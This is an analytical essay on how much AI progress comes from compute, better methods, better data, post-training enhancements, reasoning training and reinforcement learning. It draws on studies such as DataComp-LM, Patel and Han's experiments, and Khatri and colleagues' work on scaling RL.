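Each of these rates correctly measures something slightly different. An LSTM would need 1,630 times the compute to match the second model. But the growth from 1,000 to 1,630 comes entirely from training the same design with more compute, and a forecaster who attributes it to new ideas will expect it to continue even if compute stops growing. A high rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement on today's models.

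The figure of exactly 0% depends on mixture of experts always giving a gain of 2. If its gain grows with compute, as Tian and colleagues found, the same series would show progress against dense transformers too, again without any new invention.

Most published estimates rest on the assumption that the lines are parallel, which avoids the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a rate from whole models, makes this assumption in its main analysis and leaves the size of the effect to future work.

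### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The evidence for growing gains comes from very small models, and the LSTM curve is the weakest part. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 10^17 FLOP. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, so even the gap of 29 relies on extrapolating the curve. The total for 2023 requires extrapolating it to about 10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

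Small errors in the exponents grow large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent. The first method is the fairer test, because the second also changes the predictions at scales where they have measurements. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total.

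The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they only measure how well the points fit a line and wouldn't show whether the LSTM was badly tuned.

The LSTMs may still be poorly tuned, which is a serious concern. The recommended settings for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole measured gap between LSTMs and modern transformers at the easier target. Another overlooked setting could narrow the gap further or change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that SGD looked hopeless for transformers until researchers found the right settings. They did check that a two-layer LSTM performs worse than a single-layer one. Their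 transformer exponent agrees with other studies, but they found very little work on how LSTMs scale.

Results from 2017 provide a rough outside check on the extrapolation. Sanderson and colleagues compared the compute used by the original transformers and by the best rival translation systems, and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain. According to Forethought, the extrapolated gain over LSTMs at that scale is about 91-fold. The figures needn't match, because the rivals weren't plain LSTMs and one of them was a compute-heavy combination of several models. Still, the extrapolation gives a plausible order of magnitude for the first few steps in scale beyond the experiments.

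Anson Ho, whose own estimate the experiments set out to explain, discussed the results in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He thinks they considerably strengthen the case for scale dependence, and finds it intuitive that some designs scale better than others. But he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. He puts its extrapolation at five orders of magnitude, from its largest transformer runs to 10^23 FLOP, and calls it heroic. He also points out that the dependence on scale might change with scale, in which case a straight line fitted to tiny models would be misleading for frontier models.

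Ho also has reservations about what the paper leaves out. Its first version implied progress of 2.23 times a year (the current total works out at about 2.1), far below his best guess of 10. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, partly because Ho's includes post-training, while Gundlach and colleagues tested only pre-training. They also ran no experiments on data quality. Ho adds that scale-dependent methods can't easily explain why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

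### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If most of the measured gain appears only in larger training runs, progress at a fixed amount of compute must have been slower than the headline rate. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the smaller gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which can happen only once, so a small developer who already used transformers gained far less.

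This doesn't settle how fast methods would improve if compute were permanently limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests this may be because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that suited larger runs. Under a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought suggests that if each new scale makes new methods worthwhile, those available at 10^27 FLOP may bring larger or smaller gains than those found at smaller scales, so the historical rate could overestimate or underestimate future progress.

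## How much of the pre-training gain comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't detect any gain from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that this gain is large. He divides what forecasters call algorithmic progress into better methods and better data, and he expects data to account for more of it.

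Millidge's main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family. Its architecture and training set-up are almost the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic text (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses to test models.

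Anson Ho takes up this argument in an essay for Epoch AI and compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. He doubts that design changes alone could explain this, because the two designs don't look that different, and he thinks better data explains much of the gain.

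Millidge wrote from experience and offered little detailed evidence, but he proposed a test. Researchers could train models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same compute each time, and see where the improvement comes from. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

### Why loss is a poor measure of data

Prediction loss is a poor way to score the models in such a test because it depends on the text used for testing. A model trained on textbooks will predict an unseen textbook well and a forum thread badly. Testing each model on the kind of text it was trained on doesn't help, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained and tested on near-identical product pages would have a very low loss but still be useless.

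Testing every model on the same text favours those trained on the most similar data. For example, adding Wikipedia to the training data lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles. But adding thousands of solved mathematics problems might raise an exam score a lot and hardly change the loss on an encyclopedia. Ho and colleagues base their threefold annual rate on loss, so it probably misses much of the benefit that Millidge has in mind.

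This also affects how to read the ablation results, which left a factor of 6.5 unexplained. After an online discussion treated the experiments as support for the data argument, one of their co-authors replied that the paper doesn't claim data must fill the gap. The total and the part explained both concern loss, and nobody understands well how loss relates to task performance. The factor of 6.5 isn't an upper limit on data's contribution either, since better data can raise benchmark scores without changing either figure much.

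### Keeping the method fixed and changing the text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) varied only the data, keeping the training procedure fixed at each of five scales from 2 × 10^19 to about 10^22 FLOP. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and scored the models on up to 53 tests. Their Core score averages the results of 22 of these tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

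These are the Core scores of models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 140 billion tokens:

| Training data | Core score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline, the team's own dataset | 44.1 |

Most of the team's advantage came from a simple filter. They trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text, and kept the 10% of pages that it rated highest. Switching the good examples from Wikipedia to instruction-and-answer examples and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations raised the Core score from 35.7 to 41.0. The tests consist largely of questions, so selecting pages that resemble answers may give an advantage on them. The team checked for leaked test questions, and removing the matches they found didn't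 lower the scores.

Gains from separate data improvements can't simply be added together. Mixing in Wikipedia, books and other respected sources raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit in compute by comparing their models with Meta's. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 280 billion tokens, used about a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B. It scored 5 points higher on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, about the same on Core, and 2.3 points lower on the average of all 53 tests. The gain is therefore above, near or below sevenfold, depending on the test.

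This comparison also includes every other difference between the two developers. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on nearly 300 tokens per parameter, although about 20 makes the best use of training compute. Developers do this to get a small model that needs little compute to run. Because the last tokens improve the model very little, a modest difference in data quality can look like a large saving in training compute.

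Gundlach and colleagues cite the study's claim of a tenfold gain for its best dataset. They add that most earlier web datasets in the study are within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. This suggests that the choice among older public datasets mattered only moderately, and that much of the gain came with the newer filters.

The ranking of datasets was fairly stable across scales. Results from the smallest models correlated at 0.84 with those from the 7-billion-parameter models, and results from the 3-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98. A developer can therefore choose data by testing it on small models. But a stable ranking doesn't mean that the best dataset saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

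### Changing both the method and the text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han came closest to running the test Millidge wanted. Patel hosts a podcast on AI and Han is a college student. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training method and one public dataset. The methods range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

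Patel and Han trained combinations of these with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size for each combination and compute budget. All the models used the same tokeniser. Because the training text varied, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, or 1.51 times a year. The newer methods gave a gain of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. Changing both together gave a gain of about 15, or 1.57 times a year.

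The combined gain is much smaller than 44-fold, the product of 12.0 and 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one budget. But effects that are independent in scores may not be independent in compute, since an extra point can take more compute on one curve than on another.

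Data's share therefore depends on how the calculation divides the 15-fold gain. If data contributed a factor of 12, a factor of about 1.25 remains for methods, and data's share is about 92% on a logarithmic scale. If methods contributed a factor of 3.7, a factor of about 4 remains for data, and its share is about 52%.

The small scale of the experiment probably favours data as well. The largest run used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from the good parts of a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. Many improvements in method help keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which brings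 no benefit at 10^19 FLOP.

The measured gain from better data also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, which includes biomedical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this material may not help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile could well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

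One reader of the post objected that Patel and Han should have used generative perplexity, which measures how well a separate model predicts the tested model's output. That would avoid the bias towards multiple-choice questions, but the result would then depend on the separate model's training data. A more serious limitation is that Patel and Han could tune only a few of the training settings. They acknowledge that the uncertainty about methods is larger than their error bars show.

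### GPT-2 for $73

Nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a rough comparison over a similar period. It matches GPT-2's score on Core, the measure from *DataComp-LM*, after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, nearly 600 times as much.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a possible breakdown of that factor. He says he has no experience training language models and offers the numbers as a plausible guess.

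| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Reduces the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from better hardware | 6 | No |
| Software that makes better use of the hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Yes |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

Only the last two rows count as algorithmic progress. Together they give a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year, which is 1.35 for data multiplied by 1.26 for methods. These rates are close to those Patel and Han later measured, but they are based on a guess, so they add little support to the measurements.

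The hardware figure is the best supported of the four, because it comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year. The figure of 2.5 for better use of hardware is less certain. According to a commenter on the post, large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in several runs since 2022, an improvement of less than twofold. If 2.5 is too high for nanochat as well, data or methods must account for more of the gain.

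Byrnes also warns against counting such work twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the share it uses falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times as efficient, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% shouldn't also multiply by 1.5.

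Nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, while GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit. Byrnes would be shocked if this made no major difference to scores on a test of reasoning and knowledge. Training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of text would measure the effect of the data directly.

Comparisons between finished models are seldom this clean. The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed only about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach a given score on a common-sense test, and took this as evidence of a large gain in methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, because DeepMind's models differed from the others in both methods and data.

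### Know-how, paid experts and synthetic text

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the distinction between data and methods. In an interview with Patel in August 2026, before the results came out, he said the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered web dataset, is better described as an algorithmic improvement. Researchers achieved this improvement by learning how to collect and filter pages, and they could test their ideas on a few chips without paying anyone to write new text. He thinks paid experts contributed very little to the improvement in pre-training data.

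This is partly a dispute about words, since the usual definition of algorithmic progress includes better data. But the source of the gain affects who can obtain it. Anyone can download FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline, and a small developer can copy a published filter, but a company that buys text from experts can keep it private. Patel puts much more weight on expert data than Greenblatt does, although the spending they argued about also pays for material used in post-training.

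Synthetic text raises the same counting problem as distillation. A larger model often generates the text, and Ho's essay points out that the usual count of training compute leaves out that model's compute.

Ho isn't convinced that synthetic text and distillation explain the high annual rates, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text. Most of their datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and they note that selecting from a fixed stock of text can improve training data only so far. If synthetic text can't extend that stock without making models worse, they expect the main source of pre-training progress to stall.

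## Gains from post-training techniques and from reasoning models

The pre-training experiments all end with a base model, so they can't measure the gains from later work on it. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate these gains by surveying fourteen techniques they call post-training enhancements. The term is broader than post-training in the usual sense, because some of the techniques involve no training.

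Post-training techniques can be sorted into five groups. The first teaches a model to use tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. The second changes the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step. The third, scaffolding, surrounds the model with a program that splits up a task, stores notes and passes information between copies of the model. The fourth generates many candidate answers and chooses among them, and the fifth improves the data used for fine-tuning.

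Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers and ran no experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with a post-training technique outperformed a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. The true gain must be at least that large. When they found no such case, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and calculated the gain from that line.

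Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at between 5 and 30 on the relevant benchmarks. No technique needed more than about 10% of the pre-training compute to set up, and many needed less than 0.1%. Most left inference compute unchanged, but a few raised it about a hundredfold.

### A verifier for mathematics problems

One example is a 2021 experiment with GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. For each test problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

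A 6.7-billion-parameter model with a verifier scored higher than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute. Adding the verifier therefore improved the score more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

Training the verifier was a one-time step that used about 150 million tokens (7,500 problems × 100 solutions × roughly 200 tokens), or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pre-training.

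The small model with its verifier needs almost 8 times as much compute per question as the large model it outperforms. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the compute the small model needs to write one, while the large model needs 26 times as much for a single answer.

The small model saves about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in training but uses about 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP more on each question, assuming that running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. By this rough calculation, the saving is gone after some 650 million questions. A laboratory will never ask that many to test what a model can do, but the users of a popular product might.

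Developers can often use more inference compute in place of training compute. With AlphaCode, a programming model from DeepMind, a 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version that was trained with a hundred times as much compute but wrote only a thousand programs per problem.

### What the range of 5 to 30 leaves out

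The range describes typical results, and the individual estimates vary much more widely:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
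| Verifier for mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the verifier on human checks of each reasoning step | About 8 | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions and then trained on human preferences | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The estimate that checking each step is equivalent to using about 8 times the pre-training compute relies on a straight line through two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The technique raised the score by 8 percentage points, while using about 200 times the pre-training compute raised it by 20. The technique's gain is two-fifths as large, so the equivalent compute multiple is 200^(8/20), or about 8. Counting only the technique's compute also leaves out the work of the people who labelled 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours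 even at five seconds a step.

The 3,900 figure for InstructGPT comes from multiplying two gains, at least 30 from fine-tuning and at least 130 from reinforcement learning. It is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the reinforcement learning was meant to increase, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic.

A very large gain may also mean that more pre-training barely helps on the chosen test. For one mathematics model, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on the hardest test, and the paper concedes that some of these estimates look implausible. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that favour their technique.

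As with the pre-training innovations, the gains from separate techniques may not multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques on the same task brings diminishing returns, but they found too few studies to measure this. They also note that larger models often benefit more from these techniques.

### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, after training it with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the resulting gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

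They needed pairs of models that differed only in reasoning training. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at two settings for how long it reasons, and o3. The o3 pair is the most doubtful, since OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer model, GPT-4.1. For Anthropic, they compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was the same model plus reasoning training.

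The three tests were GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions; MATH level 5, which has difficult problems from school competitions; and OTIS Mock AIME, which has practice problems for a harder competition.

For each test, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. They then found the point on the curve where the score equals that of the reasoning model. If the curve is f, the reasoning model's score is s and the ordinary model's training compute is C, the gain is

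g = f⁻¹(s) / C

On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its higher setting showed an estimated gain of roughly 9 times over GPT-4o. Across the models and tests, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably achieved these gains with less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models.

Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. They had few data points, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. The curve could also understate the gain. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes extra compute look more effective than it is, so GPT-4o would seem to need less of it to match o1.

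The gain from reasoning varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed to reason for up to 64,000 tokens, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's wider collection of benchmarks, about 10% showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. These included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

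Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, because the training then has a clear score. There are exceptions, such as AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, where reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI had probably trained with more compute. But most benchmarks have checkable answers, so the 90% that improved may overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

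*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, lists reinforcement learning, both on human preferences and on checkable tasks, among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as ‘efficiency’". A reader of the post replied that these gains are quantifiable, because a small model with this training can match a much larger base model without it. That is true where the larger model can do the task to some extent. But the same reader added that reinforcement learning had made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-4, which seems to me to favour Byrnes.

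The ratio is undefined if no amount of extra compute would let the old method achieve the result. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is true of agents, and give no figure for tasks that a language model can't do on its own.

### How much comes from longer answers

Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended reasoning switched off. In that mode, it showed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would split into roughly threefold from training and threefold from longer reasoning.

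The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that longer answers account for much more than half of the gain. Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the half that Ho and Berg credit to training includes some gain from longer answers.

Ord used the same Epoch AI data and pair of models. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it generated and drew a line through them. The gap between the older model's score and this line, at the older model's answer length, is the improvement from training alone. The rest comes from generating answers up to 30 times as long.

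| Test | Improvement at equal length | Improvement from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and this affects Mock AIME most. Ord found that the effect of training was still much smaller than the effect of length when he used an S-shaped curve instead.

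However, his split depends on improving the model at a fixed length first and lengthening the answers second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't write chains 30 times as long, and the data don't show what it would have scored if it had. If the extra length had helped it very little, most of the improvement would be due to the training that made long chains useful. The two contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the other, and Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use long chains productively.

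The distinction matters more for costs, because a company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. In an online debate that cited Ord's analysis, one participant objected that the growth of inference compute doesn't prove that most AI improvement comes from it, and that developers have found many ways to make inference cheaper. The first point is fair, since Ord examined only one pair of models.

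*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that pace, a long answer that costs 30 times as much as a short one today would fall to the short answer's current price in about one and a half to two years. Part of the fall comes from better hardware and economic forces. Short answers also get cheaper, so a long answer may well remain 30 times as expensive as a short one.

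The tenfold gain therefore saves training compute only for someone willing to pay to generate the longer answers. Ord's figures imply a smaller gain when answers are the same length.

### Turning a single step into an annual rate

The tenfold gain compares two kinds of model and has no time period, so it isn't a rate. To convert it to an annual rate, a forecaster has to choose a number of years, T, over which to spread the gain, g. The annual factor is then g^(1/T). For a tenfold gain, that factor is 10 if the gain is spread over one year, about 2.2 over three years and about 1.6 over five.

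The measurement doesn't determine T, the number of years over which to spread the gain. GPT-4o was first released in May 2024 and o1-preview in September, and spreading the gain over those four months would give a rate of 1,000 times a year. Setting T to one year assumes that developers will find something as valuable as reasoning training every year, while setting it to five assumes that they found nothing else in post-training during the other four.

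Adding the earlier techniques to the calculation doesn't solve the problem. Step-by-step prompts, verifiers and reasoning training all work partly by having the model write more before it gives a final answer, so their gains probably overlap. GPT-4o had also been through instruction training, so comparing it with o1 means starting from a model that already has some of the older gains.

SaferAI's *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tries to derive a trend from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model would become as people added new techniques to it. It could make only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. It mainly recommended running experiments, especially on how well different techniques combine.

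Trends in overall capability offer some indirect evidence of these gains. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the organisation's capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. A single improvement would raise the index once without changing its later growth, so a lasting increase in pace suggests that further improvements followed. But the index covers finished models, and developers were also putting more compute into reinforcement learning, which can raise scores without better methods.

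The pattern across tests does suggest that reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions. However, the analysis had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

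### Anthropic's informal figure

The only annual figure in circulation for post-training comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The footnote estimates that effective compute grew about 35 times a year between 2018 and early 2024, which is the product of growth in training compute (4.2 times a year), better algorithms (2.8 times) and post-training enhancements (3 times). It cites published studies for the first two factors but only labels the third an "informal estimate", and Anthropic published no derivation.

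Anthropic nevertheless used the figure to set one of its capability thresholds, the point where AI could bring about two years of progress in one. It calculated this as 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Because the calculation squares the post-training factor, the threshold would be about 310-fold if that factor were 1.5 instead of 3, and about 5,000-fold if it were 6.

Anthropic didn't rely on the figure elsewhere in the same document. The policy called for new safety testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic set the second threshold in months because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. The estimate also covers a period that ended before o1, so it can't include any gains from reasoning models.

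When Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, he knew of no measured annual rate for post-training. He listed Anthropic's figure but doubted that the company meant it to be taken seriously. Some estimates based on whole models include part of the post-training gain but can't isolate it, because companies publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

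## Gains from reinforcement learning

Reasoning models improved quickly after o1, but developers were also using far more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Running the same RL method for ten times as long increases training compute without improving the algorithm, so an estimate of algorithmic progress in RL has to exclude gains from the added compute.

### How much training compute goes to RL

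One of the few firm figures for RL compute is for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

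xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart suggesting that the company had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, doubted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had quite reached that point, but thought they were probably close.

The Economist reported in October 2026, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that "RL-related techniques" use more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article gives no source for either number. "Computing resources" could also include experiments that never become part of a released model, and "RL-related techniques" is a loose category. The share has clearly risen a lot, but its current size is uncertain.

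Growth in RL compute is easily mistaken for algorithmic progress. In Ord's illustration, RL adds 1% to the compute used in pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3, so RL compute grows tenfold while total training compute grows by only 9%. A forecaster who compares scores with total training compute will attribute nearly all of the improvement from the added RL compute to better methods.

Some of the gain from scaling up RL arguably counts as algorithmic progress, because moving compute from pre-training to RL can produce a better model for the same total, just as the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to data did. But developers can raise RL's share of training compute from a twentieth to a half only once. After RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

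### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results of RL methods change with more compute. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems whose answers a program could check.

At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A correct attempt scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, and the training procedure compared each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, the average was −0.5, so the correct attempts were 1.5 above it and the others 0.5 below. The procedure then made the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed, every score equaled the average and the model learned nothing from that problem.

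The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts at them that were correct. They fitted it with the equation

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds however long training continues. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the possible improvement. B is the steepness of the climb. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is a stretched S.

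If a new method halves C_mid and leaves the other values unchanged, it reaches every pass rate with half the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2 at every scale, as in the simple picture of parallel lines. If a method changes A, its compute-equivalent gain varies with scale.

Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours instead of arithmetic operations, so their results also include gains from keeping the chips busier, which aren't algorithmic progress.

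### Which choices raised the ceiling

The team began with a basic recipe and changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put the old options back one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Effect when added to the basic recipe | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling about the same |
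| CISPO instead of DAPO (formulas that turn scores into adjustments) | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same, slower climb |
| PipelineRL (sends updated weights to the chips making attempts without waiting for a batch to finish) | Similar ceiling, much faster climb | Ceiling about the same, slower climb |
| Leaving out problems on which all 16 attempts got the same score | Higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same |
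| Rescaling scores across the whole batch instead of within each problem | Little difference | Ceiling about the same |

The two sets of tests gave different results for the ceiling. More precise arithmetic, for example, corrects small rounding differences between the chips that generate attempts and those that adjust the weights. These differences did a lot of damage with the older formulas but hardly any in ScaleRL's 8-billion-parameter model. As in the pre-training experiments, a component's value depends on the other components used with it.

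The later tests deserve more weight. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the researchers usually left the first 1,500 out of their fits, so the low ceilings come from extending a short stretch of curve. (The paper is also inconsistent about PipelineRL, which its main text credits mostly with speed and an appendix with a higher ceiling too.)

A higher token limit, a larger batch and a larger model each raised ScaleRL's performance ceiling more reliably. Allowing the model about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, as did increasing the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048. Both changes slowed early training. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute, not counting the extra compute used to pre-train Scout.

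### How well early results predicted later ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its predictions for the next 50,000 were close. They did the same with Scout, using 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, and the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

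In each case, the researchers used the early part of a run to predict the rest of it, over a two- to threefold increase in compute. Such a prediction helps a developer decide whether to continue the run, but it is much easier than predicting a large run from separate small ones. The Chinchilla equation, by comparison, lets a developer choose a model's size before training it.

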